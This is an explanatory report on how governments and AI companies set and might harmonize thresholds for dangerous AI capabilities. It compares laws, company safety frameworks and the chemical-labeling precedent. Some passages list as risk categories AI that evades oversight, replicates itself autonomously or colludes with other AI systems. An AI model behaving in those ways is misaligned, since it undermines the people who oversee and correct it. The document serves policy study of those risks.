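# Harmonizing thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities across jurisdictions

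## What a capability threshold is and why jurisdictions draw it differently

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI system at which extra safeguards, reporting or restrictions apply. The ability could be helping an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, or autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to new machines and keeps the copies running without human help. Thresholds became a matter of international politics in 2024, when sixteen AI companies at a summit in Seoul committed to state the point at which a severe risk from one of their models would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Governments at the summit said they intended to identify thresholds too, but neither they nor the companies committed to setting the same ones.

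Harmonization means making the rules of different jurisdictions agree in some respect. Governments have long worked to harmonize rules on hazardous chemicals and on drug and pesticide residues in food, sometimes with discouraging results. Harmonizing AI thresholds requires a few distinctions, because negotiators do not always mean the same thing by "threshold."

### Capability, risk and compute

The most direct way to define "too dangerous" is to set a risk threshold, an amount of expected or probable harm that is unacceptable whatever capability causes it. The standard example comes from civil aviation, where US regulators hold that the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard figures of this kind as the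 principled basis for rules on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They concede that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to settle a decision. AI lacks the decades of records and the well-understood types of failure that aviation has.

Capability thresholds can be applied without estimating the likelihood of harm. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system able to provide clear instructions for synthesizing highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. An evaluator can test for that ability without guessing how many people would try to follow the instructions or how many would succeed. However, Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold set without regard to likelihood can be too strict, since malicious people may have no access to the model and society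 may have improved its defenses.

A compute threshold is cruder still. It uses the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model as a stand-in for capability. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, which places heavier duties on their providers. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers can count operations easily and forecast them before training begins, which is almost the only advantage of a compute threshold. Better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more and more of the models legislators meant it to cover.

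Compute, then, is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk. Koessler and colleagues propose using all three, with compute as an initial filter for models that need closer scrutiny, capability as the trigger for safeguards, and risk to help decide where to set the capability threshold. To set that threshold, a regulator decides how much harm is tolerable, uses a risk model to trace how a capability could lead to harm, and identifies the capability at which estimated harm would exceed the tolerable level if nobody added safeguards. Two governments that agree on tolerable harm could therefore still set different capability thresholds, for instance because one controls the sale of synthetic DNA and the other does not.

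Experts also tend to support capability and risk thresholds more than compute thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 specialists to rate statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Support averaged 1.13 for having capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds and 0.28 for compute thresholds, which divided respondents more than anything else in the survey. Schuett and colleagues reserve the term "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards accompany it. A tripwire is a capability threshold that triggers a response agreed in advance when it is crossed.

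### Hazard and risk

Hazard is the capacity to cause harm. Risk also accounts for how likely and how large the harm is, given exposure. Two findings on the sweetener aspartame, announced together in July 2023 in *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (IARC, 2023), show how much the two can differ. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans, citing limited evidence. JECFA, the committee on food additives of the UN's food and health agencies, reaffirmed an acceptable daily intake of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 2.8 grams for someone who weighs 70 kilograms.

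The IARC and JECFA findings on aspartame do not contradict each other. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland explained in *Aspartame* (2023) that IARC assessed the strength of the evidence that aspartame could cause cancer, whereas JECFA assessed the risk to the public from its use in food, including how much of it people consume.

A capability threshold mostly marks a level of hazard, meaning the harm a model is capable of causing. A model that can talk a beginner through making a pathogen is equally hazardous in Lisbon and Seoul. The risk depends on who can reach the model, what materials they can buy and how quickly health authorities would notice, all of which vary by country. Delegations that overlook the difference between hazard and risk can argue for a long time without realizing they are discussing different things.

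### The parts of a threshold, and the ways of sharing one

Every threshold involves four decisions, which governments can harmonize separately. The criterion specifies which ability counts and what level of it crosses the threshold. The measurement is the procedure for determining whether a system has that ability. The verdict is the judgment of whether the system has crossed the threshold, which requires deciding who judges and how sure they must be. The response is whatever action is then required.

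For help with pathogens, the criterion might be uplift, the increase in what a person can achieve with an AI system compared with the same person without it. The measurement might be a trial in which some novices work with the model and others without, or a much cheaper written test of what the model knows, and the two could well give different results. If the trial shows a gain that might be due to chance, one regulator might wait for a larger trial while another treats the doubt as reason enough to declare the threshold crossed. They would then reach opposite verdicts despite using the same criterion and measurement. Even if they reached the same verdict, one might ask only for a notification where the other would block the release.

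Schuett and colleagues define a capability threshold by capabilities together with adequate mitigations, but note that other people treat the mitigations as a response to crossing the threshold. The second definition suits negotiation better, because governments can then agree that a model has crossed a threshold while still disagreeing about what to do.

Chemical regulators faced the same problem earlier. HSE's *Background*, a page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes that a chemical could be labeled "toxic" in one country and not in another. The UN responded with the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which sets common criteria and labels. The GHS is not binding, so each country has to write it into its own law for it to take legal effect.

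Agreement also comes in different strengths. Imagine that one country demands safeguards once novices with a model succeed at twice the rate of novices without it, and that its neighbor waits until the ratio reaches three. To harmonize the criterion, both would adopt a single figure. Under mutual recognition each would keep its own figure but accept any model that the other had cleared, so a model with a ratio of 2.5 could enter the stricter country by way of the laxer one. A common floor is a shared minimum that each may exceed but not fall below. Here it would be a promise by both to act by the time the ratio reaches three, with the stricter country free to go on acting at two. (A floor on protection is therefore a ceiling on the number, which drafters can easily get backwards.)

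### Regulatory culture

The figures differ partly because jurisdictions have different regulatory cultures, meaning settled habits about what evidence justifies a rule, who decides, and who bears the burden of proof. They also differ on timing, as some legal systems prefer to set rules before a product reaches the market, while others rely more on lawsuits after it has done damage.

The central idea in the EU is the precautionary principle, which permits preventive action while the science is still uncertain. The EU treaties describe it under environmental policy, and the Court of Justice has made it a general principle of EU law (*Managing the Pandemic*, 2020). The Court expects authorities who invoke it to have made a comprehensive assessment from the most reliable data available. *Outside Looking In* (2009) calls its effect on a manufacturer seeking permission to sell a product the legal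 equivalent of "guilty until proven innocent", which is too strong as a general description. The burden of proof also varies by industry. *Differences in barriers for controlled learning about safety between biotechnology and chemistry* (2022) contrasts European biotechnology, where a firm may have to hold a product back until it can show acceptable safety, with chemicals, where restriction depends on conclusive evidence that the product is unsafe. In food and chemicals, expert agencies usually assess the risks and political bodies then decide.

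American agencies more often have to demonstrate harm before they restrict anything. *The Co-Evolution of Markets and Regulation in the Japanese Functional Food Industry* (2025) reports that, for food, EU law establishes precaution as a principle, the US Food and Drug Administration relies on risk assessment, and Japan, which has not explicitly adopted precaution, assigns risk assessment to a commission and risk management to several ministries. In 1980 the US Supreme Court threw out a workplace limit on benzene because the agency had not first found a significant risk. American courts also let people injured by a product sue for damages. Drug companies, however, must prove a new medicine safe and effective before they can sell it in the US.

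In China, the Communist Party and the state make these decisions together. The Cyberspace Administration, the main regulator of public AI services, is also the office of a Party commission. Rules issued in 2023 put the burden on providers, requiring those whose services could sway public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. State committees set the technical standards that determine much of what counts as evidence, and courts play little part in making the rules. Foreign ideas about risk also reach China. *The International Risk Governance Council* (Morgan, Florin and colleagues, 2025), a history of a Swiss-based body that advised on risk policy for twenty years, reports that researchers in China have applied the body's framework to subjects from pollution to food safety. However, we can't tell from these institutional arrangements whether Chinese limits are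 stricter or looser than those of other countries.

### A precautionary Europe and a permissive America?

The evidence on strictness in Europe and the United States does not fit very well with the familiar picture of cautious Europeans and risk-taking Americans.

The political scientist David Vogel accepts this picture for recent decades but not as a permanent trait. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), an essay in The Regulatory Review on his book of the same name, he argues that between 1960 and 1990 the United States was more likely to have the stricter standards for risks such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. Around 1990 the two sides changed places. Europe then banned hormones in beef, restricted genetically modified crops and passed a comprehensive law on chemicals. Vogel gives three connected causes. Public alarm about risks became greater in Europe than in America. Regulation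 became a partisan issue in Washington, while center-right politicians in Europe often continued to support it. The legal tests also diverged. American procedures came to guard against regulating things that turn out to be harmless (false positives), while European ones, after a series of policy failures, came to guard against letting harmful things through (false negatives).

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested the claim on risks chosen at random rather than for being memorable. They merged every list of risks they could find in the literature into a single list of 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100. For each risk, in each year from 1970 to 2004, they scored +1 if Europe had the stricter regulation, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the two tied or information was lacking. Two of the researchers scored independently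 and then resolved their disagreements. They also produced a second version of the scores that gave less weight to low-confidence judgments.

Over all risks and years, the average was 0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. European regulation became slightly stricter relative to American regulation after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last, the average rose by 0.06 or 0.12, depending on the weighting. This is equivalent to three to six risks in a hundred switching from stricter American to stricter European regulation while the rest stayed the same. Individual cases went in different directions.

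| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Shift toward greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift toward greater American strictness | 14 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Oscillating or otherwise complex | 12 |

Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They scored rules as enacted and ignored enforcement, so a jurisdiction with strict rules and weak enforcement would still look strict. They weighted every risk equally, regardless of how many people it harms. They also counted missing information as a tie, which pushes the result toward parity; for 12 of the 33 "equal" risks, they had found nothing about regulation on either side. Scores also varied by researcher. One researcher's scores favored Europe by about 0.10 more than the other's, a gap roughly as large as the whole historical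 shift, although both found the same drift after 1990.

Vogel objected that a sample weighted by importance would look different. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, replied that only five of the hundred risks show the switch he describes. Vogel had limited his subject to important health and safety risks caused by business. By a preliminary count, roughly 80 of the sampled risks involve business, and the five make up only six percent of those. On importance, Wiener and colleagues argue mostly from examples. Tobacco and fine-particle pollution, probably the deadliest risks in either side's case studies, both had stricter American rules after 1990. They also doubt one of Vogel's causes, since the US government adopted cost-benefit review of regulations about a decade before the supposed switch. The two sides nearly always agreed on the cases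 they both studied, with mad cow disease the exception, so they disagree mainly about which cases to look at.

Later work has found the same unevenness. Morgan and colleagues summarize a 2017 comparison in which Europe had stricter rules on genetically modified food and beef hormones, and America on trans fats, unpasteurized cheese and toys hidden in candy. On chicken washed in chlorine, Europeans were more cautious about chlorine by-products and Americans about salmonella. Wiener co-wrote this history and the 2005 and 2013 papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *Technological Solutions and Contested Interpretations of Scientific Results* (2020), a historian's case study, finds that California applied precaution to diesel particulates in the early 1980s and that its rules stayed ahead of European limits well past Vogel's turning point.

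Jurisdictions may differ more consistently in procedure than in strictness. For drinking water, *Addressing contaminants of emerging concern in the United States public water systems* (2026) contrasts the EU's regular watch lists of suspect substances with the US practice of regulating one contaminant at a time, but cautions against overstating even this difference.

AI is a conspicuous new technology that large companies sell, so it resembles the disputes Vogel collected more than a random entry among 2,878, and his cases deserve weight. But even on his account, the two sides reversed their positions within a generation, and both camps reject the idea of fixed national attitudes to risk. A negotiator can use regulatory culture to predict how a government will argue and what proof it will ask for, but it is a poor guide to where that government will want the threshold.

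### Why share a threshold at all

Comparability is the least contentious reason to harmonize thresholds. If two countries measure the same ability in the same way, each can interpret the other's results, and developers need not repeat the test. According to HSE, the UN expects its chemical criteria to reduce repeated testing in a similar way.

A further reason is competitive pressure. A company that stops at its threshold while its rivals carry on loses time and customers, and if a country makes its companies stop, they may leave. Both therefore have a motive to set their thresholds slightly higher than their competitors'. In its safety framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A shared threshold removes the advantage of setting a higher one, provided that everyone keeps to it. The strength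 of this pressure is uncertain, and it can also push firms toward stricter standards. Vogel observes that many global firms adopted European standards for everything they sell, including in America. Morgan and colleagues summarize a comparison that found no common pattern. Firms sometimes make different products for different markets, sometimes build one product to the strictest standard, and sometimes leave a market.

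The strongest case for harmonizing thresholds is that some harms cross borders. Food standards are a poor precedent here because a country that objects to another's residue limits can refuse its shipments. A country has no similar way to block an epidemic started with the help of a model released elsewhere, or a program that copies itself onto machines in its territory, so a strict national threshold gives little protection if a neighbor's is loose.

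Specialists seem to support internationally harmonized thresholds. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, their support averaged 1.14, compared with 1.56 for thresholds that outsiders can verify. Two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the survey is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

The main argument against harmonizing is that governments can learn from having different rules. Morgan and colleagues hold that variation lets governments compare the results of different policies, and that a plan to harmonize, or to recognize one another's rules, leaves open which standard deserves to be adopted or recognized. This is persuasive for car exhaust, where regulators can compare air quality and hospital admissions across jurisdictions. It is less persuasive for catastrophic risks, because a country might learn that its threshold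 was too high only after a catastrophe. AI regulators can safely learn from differences in measurement instead. If one institute runs trials with novices and another relies on written tests, both can see from a gap between their results that something is wrong.

The same variety guards against a shared error, because governments that all rely on one test will all miss whatever it misses. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports a related worry among experts who met at the 2025 summit in Paris. They warned of groupthink over which dangers deserve thresholds, and of applying one standard to every domain when cybercrime is an established problem and AI autonomy a novel one. The objection is strongest against a single common measurement. It is weaker against a common criterion, which governments can still test in several ways, and weakest against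 a common floor, which any government may still decide is too low.

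## Comparing the AI thresholds already in use

Before negotiators can propose a common threshold, they need an inventory of the existing ones. For each law or company policy, they should copy out the sentence that triggers its duties and record the four parts of the threshold: the criterion, who measures it, who decides whether it has been met, and the response. They should also note what the rule covers, such as models, applications, or only companies above a certain size.

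A comparison of thresholds also depends on which version of each policy it uses. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between February and July 2026. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), dated July 20, compared the cyber thresholds of three companies but used Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies that both companies had already replaced. This did not affect the comparison because the newer versions left the position on cyber unchanged, but it could have in a category where thresholds change faster.

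### Laws and government standards

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer counts the operations and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as the number of users. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

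The compute threshold determines which models the rules cover. Developers judge how dangerous a covered model is using a second set of thresholds, under a code of practice they can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company defines its own measurable "tiers" of model capability and states which tier would be unacceptable. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template with capability tiers for all four. In an earlier edition, METR notes that companies may rewrite its sample tiers, since the code does not prescribe them. Capability thresholds in the EU could therefore differ for every signatory, even though the compute threshold is the same for all.

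California's SB 53 works in a similar way but has a higher threshold. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition sets the size of the harm but not its probability, so each company has to decide for itself what "material" means. The aviation standard, by contrast, sets a probability of one in a billion for a fixed kind of failure.

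California does not test the models either. Large developers publish a framework with their own capability thresholds and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anterola and colleagues point out that the state can penalize a developer for departing from its own framework but not for missing a minimum shared by all developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figures for harm and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

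South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay from a security-policy center in Geneva, describes the law's test as a blend of compute, capability and effect on society, with roughly 10²⁶ operations as the reference point. Developers whose models meet the test must manage risks over the system's whole life and report to the science ministry. California uses the same figure to decide which developers its law covers, but in South Korea it is one of three considerations.

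GCSP also writes that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 has a dedicated tier for advanced systems at about 10²⁶ operations. The available descriptions of the framework do not support this. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European office that follows Chinese standards, the framework sorts risks into five levels by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. The summary gives no compute figure. China Briefing, a business publication, also gives none in its account of a July 2026 draft national standard that turns the framework's idea into a grading method. Negotiators should assume that China has no compute threshold unless someone produces the clause that sets one.

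A more important difference from the Western rules on advanced models is that the draft standard grades applications rather than models. The EU's AI Act also sorts AI systems by use, but separately from its rules on general-purpose models. Under the draft standard, a developer or operator classifies an application by its setting, task and capabilities, then assigns one of five security levels based on how likely and severe the harm would be. If several levels could apply, the strictest prevails. The same model could therefore receive a low grade when it drafts advertising copy and a high one when it controls machinery. Standards of this type are usually recommendations, but China Briefing notes that Chinese regulators often use them to judge compliance with binding laws.

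The US federal government keeps its threshold secret. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directs agencies to build a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order covers only cyber risk and disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Other governments could perhaps accept the NSA's determinations on trust, but they cannot adopt the threshold themselves while it remains secret.

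### Company frameworks

The EU and California both let developers set their own capability thresholds, so most of the thresholds are in company documents. Four frameworks are especially useful to compare: those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one that the Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, wrote with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing.

Biological or chemical weapons and AI that automates AI research are the only two dangers that appear in all four. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has two thresholds for weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned systems that hold positions of trust. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation,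 and AI research. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for CBRN weapons and for models able to evade oversight.

The Shanghai framework lists the most risk areas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab's first report on applying it, assesses models in seven areas, including self-replication and collusion between AI systems, which none of the three Western companies treats as a category of its own. OpenAI lists autonomous replication only as a subject for research. The Shanghai report found no model past a "red line," though some had passed the "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026 in a report of the same title.

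Comparing companies' thresholds, especially for cyber, requires reading all of each company's frameworks, because one may omit a risk that another covers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains no cyber threshold. An earlier version named the risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. Anthropic's tiers for cyber offense appear instead in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to satisfy California's SB 53. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which serves both SB 53 and the EU code, includes tiers for loss of control that its *Preparedness Framework* lacks.

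#### Capability or outcome

The frameworks also differ in what triggers a response. For cyber, OpenAI's "High" level describes what a model can do, such as automating a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's level depends on the resulting harm, because the model must give attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale." The company calls this a capability level, but it is close to a risk threshold, so an outside laboratory could not apply it by testing the model alone. An unchanged model could drop below the threshold if defenses improved.

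Neither company is entirely consistent. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that has already sped up AI progress substantially, which is an outcome, and another for AI that could fully automate a research team, which is a capability. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on use, since it applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. The Shanghai lab combines the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it.

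#### Compared with what?

Uplift is a comparison, so it needs a baseline. Google DeepMind measures misuse against a world without generative AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for its tier on helping novices with biological and chemical threats. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023, but only for novel weapons. OpenAI states no baseline for its cyber levels, and the three elements of the Shanghai scheme do not include one.

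The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that 5 percent of novices succeed at some dangerous task with the tools of 2021, 10 percent with the best models of 2023, and 20 percent with a new model. The new model quadruples the success rate against the 2021 baseline but only doubles it against the 2023 baseline, so it would cross a threshold set at a threefold increase only if the 2021 baseline were used. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's baselines are probably close in practice, since generative AI could do little for a novice in 2021. Anthropic's baseline differs substantially from both, but the difference has had limited effect so far because the baseline applies to well-funded teams seeking the skills of world-leading specialists, whom the models of 2023 could not replace.

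All three baselines are fixed. Companies can use a moving baseline later, when deciding whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that a fixed standard can hold back a careful company while others proceed, but that if each company counts only the risk it adds to what rivals have already released, total risk can creep upward. Google DeepMind allows its reviewers to consider whether another company's model has the same capability and weaker safeguards. Anthropic permits similar reasoning but requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when that reasoning plays a major part in the decision. Two companies could therefore agree that a model had crossed a threshold and still respond differently, depending on what their competitors had done.

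#### Verdicts and responses

All three Western companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision, while Google DeepMind leaves it to an internal governance body. OpenAI describes its decision as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, and sometimes treats a threshold as crossed because it cannot show otherwise. It did this in August 2026 with a forthcoming model called Astra, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, its highest level.

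Companies differ in how firmly they commit to act when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and recommends a level of security for the model's weights. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to take the industry-wide measures on its own.

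### The inventory in one table

| Source of the threshold | Criterion | Measurement | Verdict | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10²⁵ operations for coverage, then company-defined tiers for four risks | Developer counts operations and tests the model | Commission on coverage; developer on tiers, subject to review | Assess and reduce risks; report incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations for coverage, then company thresholds for catastrophic risk | Developer | Developer | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 15 days |
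| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same harm figures as California | Developer | Developer | Publish a framework; report incidents in 72 hours |
| South Korea | About 10²⁶ operations, with capability and social effect | Developer | Developer, under government criteria | Manage risks; report to the ministry |
| China, Framework 2.0 and draft standard | Five levels, with no known compute figure | Developer or operator grades each application | Developer or operator; strictest level prevails | Safeguards by level; standard usually not binding |
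| US order of June 2026 | Classified level of cyber ability | Federal agencies | NSA director | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Capability or use; no cyber threshold | Company tests | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company plan, plus recommendations to the industry |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Capability, at two levels | Company tests and outside experts | Company | Safeguards before deployment, or during development at the top level |
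| Google DeepMind | Mostly outcome for misuse; mixed for AI research | Early-warning tests | Internal governance body | Safeguards, safety case, security level |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI | Red and yellow lines in seven areas | Lab's own tests | Lab | Yellow warns; red is intolerable |

Companies reach nearly all of these verdicts themselves. The EU and the US federal government can decide which models fall under their rules, but only the NSA director bases that decision on the government's own capability tests.

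### Two models in April 2026

In April 2026 two models with similar hacking ability came under very different rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had both attempted the same 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Anterola and colleagues report that each averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. No earlier model in their comparison had completed it.

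OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, so its *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before release. Anthropic had removed the cyber category from its voluntary policy two months earlier, so its Mythos Preview had no cyber threshold to meet, even though it scored higher than GPT-5.5. Under Google DeepMind's wording, neither model could have been classified until someone estimated the expected harm. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model can meet OpenAI's High level without yet triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

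With only ten attempts, a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the two models were equally capable, so the scores do not prove that Mythos Preview was the stronger attacker. But they make it hard to argue that it was much weaker, which is enough for this comparison.

Anthropic did address the danger despite the missing threshold. It limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, and its compliance framework already graded cyber offense. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes that legislation cover cyber risk, along with biological risk and two others. But OpenAI had committed in advance to a response at a stated level, while Anthropic's voluntary policy left the company free to decide on its response when the time came.

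The two companies had the same measurement but did not reach the same verdict, because one of them had no criterion to judge it against. Common tests are probably the easiest thing for governments to agree on, but they would have made no difference in this case.

### Wording, substance and regulatory culture

Many of the differences between these documents are in wording. "Tiers," "critical capability levels" and "red lines" are all names for capability thresholds or something close to them. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's cyber level describe roughly the same harm, and they consider a common threshold feasible there. They don't consider one feasible for OpenAI's Critical level, which has no counterpart in the other two policies they compared. Some differences in the Chinese levels come from translation. SESEC translates the third of the five levels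 as "considerable" risk and China Briefing as "relatively serious," but the Chinese term is probably the same.

Small changes in wording still need checking. OpenAI's compliance document repeats California's figures but counts only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. The omission may have no legal effect, since OpenAI gives the figures as one example of severe harm. It would matter a good deal in a shared threshold, because an attack that killed ten people and badly injured 200 would cross California's version but not OpenAI's.

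Other differences are substantive, and redrafting would not remove them. China's draft standard grades applications, while SB 53 and the EU's rules on systemic risk concern models, so a Chinese level has no direct equivalent in those rules. Differences are also substantive when one company has a threshold that another lacks, or when a baseline moves from 2021 to 2023. The size of the harm varies most. California's definition of catastrophe starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, while Britain's National Risk Register, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, starts at 1,000 deaths. Anthropic expressly declines to use the statutory definitions in its voluntary policy, and for novel weapons it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. Delegates who all say they want to prevent catastrophes may be working from figures that differ by a factor of many thousands.

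The difference between the EU and US thresholds may partly reflect regulatory culture. The EU's presumption looks precautionary, since a developer above 10²⁵ operations has to argue that it shouldn't apply. The figure also fits this explanation, because negotiators settled on it in December 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of the day, at about twice that amount. The US order issued a few weeks earlier used 10²⁶, which no known model had reached. But one pair of numbers is weak evidence, and Anthropic, an American company, now proposes 10²⁵ for American law, with exemptions for smaller firms.

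China's levels have a clearer local origin. The upper four closely resemble the grades that its emergency law has long applied to accidents and natural disasters, and relying on a standards committee is equally characteristic of China. American practice is harder to attribute to culture. Within three years the federal government went from mandatory reporting above a public compute threshold, to no threshold, to voluntary access above a secret one. The party in power explains these changes better, since a settled habit would not change that fast.

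Culture explains even less about the companies. The Shanghai lab's framework has more in common with OpenAI's than with the Chinese government's own standard. The most precautionary rule of evidence in the inventory, that a company should act when it cannot rule out a danger, comes from American firms and from Google DeepMind in London, which applies it to models that might undermine human control. One reason for the resemblance is that companies influenced governments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute in Oxford, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. That helps explain how OpenAI can satisfy both California and the EU with one document. The governments differ much more over who may overrule a company's judgment than over which dangers to list.

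## Choosing what to make common: how chemical hazard classes were agreed

Toxicologists measure a poison's strength by its LD50, the dose that kills half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower figure means a stronger poison. In November 2000, Lube Media's *Global Harmonisation of Hazard Communication*, an article for the lubricants trade, compared how different authorities classified a substance with an oral LD50 of 257 mg/kg. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan and Korea called it toxic. Those in the EU, Australia, Malaysia and Thailand called it harmful, and New Zealand's called it hazardous. India considered it non-toxic and China not dangerous. Under the UN's transport rules it was slightly toxic as a liquid but unclassified as a solid.

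All these regulators had the same number, much as OpenAI and Anthropic had similar hacking scores in April 2026, but they disagreed about the criterion for classifying the substance. Most large economies would now put it in the same category, which makes the GHS a useful precedent for agreeing on levels of AI capability.

### From Rio to adoption

The mandate came from the 1992 UN Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro, which asked for a global system of classification and labeling, "if feasible, by the year 2000." In 1989, India had already proposed a resolution at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, asking it to assess how big a task harmonization would be. The ILO's *Proposed Harmonisation of Chemical Hazard Communication in the Globally Harmonised System* (2001) traces the project to that resolution. Transport was already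 well ahead, since UN experts had published recommendations on dangerous cargo in 1956 and most UN members had since written them into law.

No single organization covered the whole subject. UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the UN's training institute, explains that a coordinating group divided the work among three organizations. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, took health and environmental hazards. The UN's transport experts took physical hazards such as fire and explosion, in cooperation with the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO also took labels and safety data sheets, the technical documents supplied with chemicals to workplaces.

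The group built mainly on the four "major" systems of the United States, Canada, the EU and the UN transport experts. India had proposed the work, but neither its rules nor China's were among the four.

The group also agreed early on principles that the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) still lists. Under these principles, harmonization must not reduce protection for workers, consumers or the environment, regulators should accept valid test data from the old systems, and every existing system would have to change. The last requirement made it harder for any delegation to present its own rules as the final system.

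The OECD then worked on one type of hazard at a time. According to OECD's *Classification criteria for health hazards and hazards to the environment (including mixtures)* (2001), its experts began by analyzing the existing systems, including the scientific basis and rationale of each. They then drafted a common proposal, and where they could not agree, they wrote the disputed points into the draft as alternatives. The OECD approved most of its criteria for single substances in November 1998 but did not finish the criteria for mixtures until May 2001. Lube Media named the differences between European and American treatment of mixtures as one of the major obstacles.

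A new UN subcommittee adopted the GHS in December 2002, and the UN's Economic and Social Council endorsed it in July 2003. Negotiators had considered a binding mechanism but judged it impracticable for the time being, Lube Media reported.

### Five categories and the lines they replaced

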